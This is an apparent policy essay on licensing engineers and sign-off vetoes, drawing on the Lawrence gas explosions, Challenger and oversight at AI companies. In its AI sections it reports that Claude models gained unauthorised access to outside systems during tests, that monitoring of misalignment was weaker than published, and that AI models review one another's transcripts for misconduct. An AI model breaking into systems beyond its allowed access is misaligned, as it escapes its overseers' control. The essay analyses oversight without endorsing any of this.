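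The study is weak evidence against a compulsory licence, because it compares strict states with lenient ones and doesn't identify who held a licence. If strict rules raised licensed civil engineers' pay by 10 per cent and nobody else's, average pay for all civil engineers would rise by about 3 per cent, which is within the study's margin of error. An engineer could also have a veto without earning more, and the study didn't measure safety.

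Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied many occupations that some American states license and others don't. They estimate that licensing reduces the total benefit that workers and customers get from an occupation by about 12 per cent. However, customers were willing to pay more for the work, which offset 80 per cent of the rise in prices. If a licence raised the price of a $100 job to $110, for example, customers would value the job at about $8 more.

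This suggests that customers find licensed work somewhat better, or at least believe it is. It is a poor guide to AI, where buyers often can't judge the product and the person harmed may not be the buyer, as when a hospital's software misses a patient's heart attack.

### An unsigned plan in Massachusetts

On 13 September 2018 a crew in Lawrence, Massachusetts, was replacing an old cast-iron gas main. The regulators that controlled the local gas supply took their pressure readings from lines attached to the old main. When the crew disconnected the main, the pressure inside it fell, and the regulators opened fully to compensate. High-pressure gas flowed into homes, causing fires and explosions that killed one person, sent at least 21 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

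The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates pipeline accidents, found that the field engineer who planned the work had no professional engineer (PE) licence. According to the NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review (Urgent)* (2018), he had not looked at the drawings that showed the sensing lines and knew little about why the lines mattered. Another department had the maps but didn't review the plan, because the engineer thought the work wouldn't affect that department. Massachusetts exempted utilities from the rule that a licensed engineer must approve such plans.

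The NTSB believed that a review by every department, together with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the mistake. That is plausible, but a review by the department that had the maps might have been enough, and a licensed engineer might have missed the mistake without those maps. About four years earlier, the gas company had also stopped requiring a technician to watch the pressure during this kind of work. A technician might have helped the crew avoid the disaster even with a bad plan.

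Massachusetts ended its exemption, and Danielle Boykin of NSPE urged other states to do the same. In 2019 the NTSB asked every state to require a licensed engineer's approval for gas projects. Nineteen states already required this and the other 31 had exemptions, according to CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions*. NSPE concedes that licensing every engineer wouldn't prevent every accident.

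Nobody in Lawrence refused to sign, so the inquiry can't show whether a licensed engineer would have resisted pressure from managers. The space shuttle Challenger disaster, which killed seven astronauts in January 1986, is a better test. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the cold. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers reversed the advice. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed it.

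NASA wanted a signature, but the company could choose who signed. A rule that only the engineer in charge may sign would have made it harder to switch signers, but might not have prevented it. The managers who overruled the engineers included the vice president for engineering, who could probably have claimed to be the engineer in charge.

### Who can stop an AI release

AI companies sometimes hold back models or slow down without any licensed engineer being involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's safety record and lists delaying its Mythos model among its costly decisions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after AI agents broke into outside systems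 in 2026.

Company leaders made these decisions and could have made different ones. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a release. Anthropic has a policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that the policy's third version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. A legal veto would reduce that flexibility, which is a reason to expect companies to resist one.

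Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust may ask for an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so by August. Like the trust's right to ask for a review, an engineer's right to refuse would be worth little if nobody used it.

Having someone in charge would do more to prevent some failures than having someone who can refuse. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. An engineer who had to sign a statement that the filters covered every way of reaching the model would have had a strong reason to check the contractors' access.

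Employees who can't stop a release may still be able to report it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks at frontier AI developers. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. The largest developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously within the company.

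SB 53's protection is narrow. It sets the same high threshold for catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, so an engineer worried about a triage model that misses heart attacks one at a time would probably have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also protects the person who speaks up but doesn't stop the release, so the model may have been in use for months by the time an official reads the complaint.

### What METR could see from outside

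If outsiders could judge a company's safety work well, engineers would have less need for a veto. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are a useful test of this. In an August report on its models up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, then assessed the company's argument.

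Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

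Reviewers can find weak steps in a safety argument just by reading it, but they can't tell whether it leaves out an inconvenient test, which an engineer inside the company might know.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis, though it can still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Without that evidence, readers have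 to trust METR's judgement.

Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. The evaluators at METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An engineer could have signed the public wording without lying, but a professional code that also banned misleading statements would have given the engineer grounds to ask for METR's version.

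METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among its recent changes. The update may have been sensible, but an evaluator who objects to such a change can't prevent it.

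METR's work did have one practical effect. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that their earlier search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts led them to a fourth case in which a Claude model had gained access to a real outside system during a test. METR's evaluators needed no licence or veto for this, because agreeing to share the records was enough to make the company look again.

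Cotra warns that talk of auditing may be premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A licensed engineer would have the same problem, because defending a refusal before a manager or a court requires a standard. For triage software, that standard could be a limit on missed heart attacks, but nobody has an equivalent limit for scheming.

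### Approving work that AI agents did

Responsible charge requires an engineer to direct the work personally, but AI companies increasingly give that work to AI. According to Calvin's list, Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. The company's risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

Nobody could check all of this work by reading it. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found no other case as serious, but anyone who signed off on that result would be vouching for the first scan and for Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other Claude models. The company had also relied on an AI agent for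 its earlier search, which missed a set of transcripts.

An engineer can still test the reviewing model. Suppose staff hide 300 known break-ins among the transcripts and the model finds all of them. The engineer can then be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 100 break-ins of that kind. One person can understand and defend that claim. If the same model did both the work and the checking, though, the engineer should also ask whether it would miss its own typical mistakes.

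Smaller products have a more ordinary version of this problem. Suppose AI agents make 200 changes a week to the triage software, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to understand each one. Reading them all would take about 67 hours. The company could hire a second engineer, but then someone would have to be responsible for how the two halves of the work fit together. Or the engineer could decide in advance which changes the agents may make without asking, such as correcting a label on the screen, and personally approve anything that affects a patient's ranking. Civil engineers do something similar when they specify how a contractor must test the concrete instead of watching every lorry unload.

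In its position on AI, NSPE doesn't explain how an engineer should approve work that AI has done, but it does want upgrades to meet the same standard of care as the original launch. Read strictly, that would require a new assessment for every retrained model, and perhaps for many of the 200 weekly changes.

A strict licensing board could also decide that an engineer who can't follow the agents' work isn't in charge of it and mustn't sign. The company would then have to slow its agents to a pace people can supervise. This might affect AI companies more than any examination would. It would be very expensive, so the companies would probably press the board to accept automated checks instead.

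### What would make a signature count

A credential is most likely to change a decision if the law requires it for one clearly defined act, such as approving a triage model for use on patients. The law would have to cover employees, without the kind of exemptions that most engineers in manufacturing rely on. It would also have to give the engineer access to the test results and enough time to read them. A voluntary certificate would have much less effect, though a hospital or an insurer could give it some force by refusing to deal with suppliers who have no certified engineer.

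A signature required only at release would have come too late to prevent the four Anthropic incidents, which happened during tests. Anthropic already reviews a new model before using it internally, and a legislator could require the signature at that review.

Companies would still be tempted to look for another signer, as Morton Thiokol did. The law could require them to report every refusal to a regulator, with the reasons and the name of anyone who later approved the same system. A second engineer could still disagree with the first, but the regulator would have a record of it.

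Researchers could use Massachusetts to test whether compulsory approval works. They could count how often engineers rejected or corrected gas plans before and after the state ended its exemption, and compare the results with those from states that kept theirs. Serious explosions are too rare to be a useful measure, but corrected plans should be common enough to count.

A similar count for AI could be hard to interpret, because licensed engineers who never refused to approve a release might be fixing problems early or giving in to pressure. To tell the difference, an AI company could run a trial on unreleased products. Researchers would hide serious faults in some of them and give the engineers a real veto. For a random half of the products, they would also set a tight deadline and have a manager press for approval. If engineers blocked most of the faulty products when they had time but approved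 them under pressure, better examinations wouldn't help much. The company would then repeat the trial with protection against dismissal, or with a regulator receiving each refusal, to see whether the engineers resisted the pressure. The trial couldn't reproduce the fear of losing a licence, so it might underestimate the effect of a real licence.
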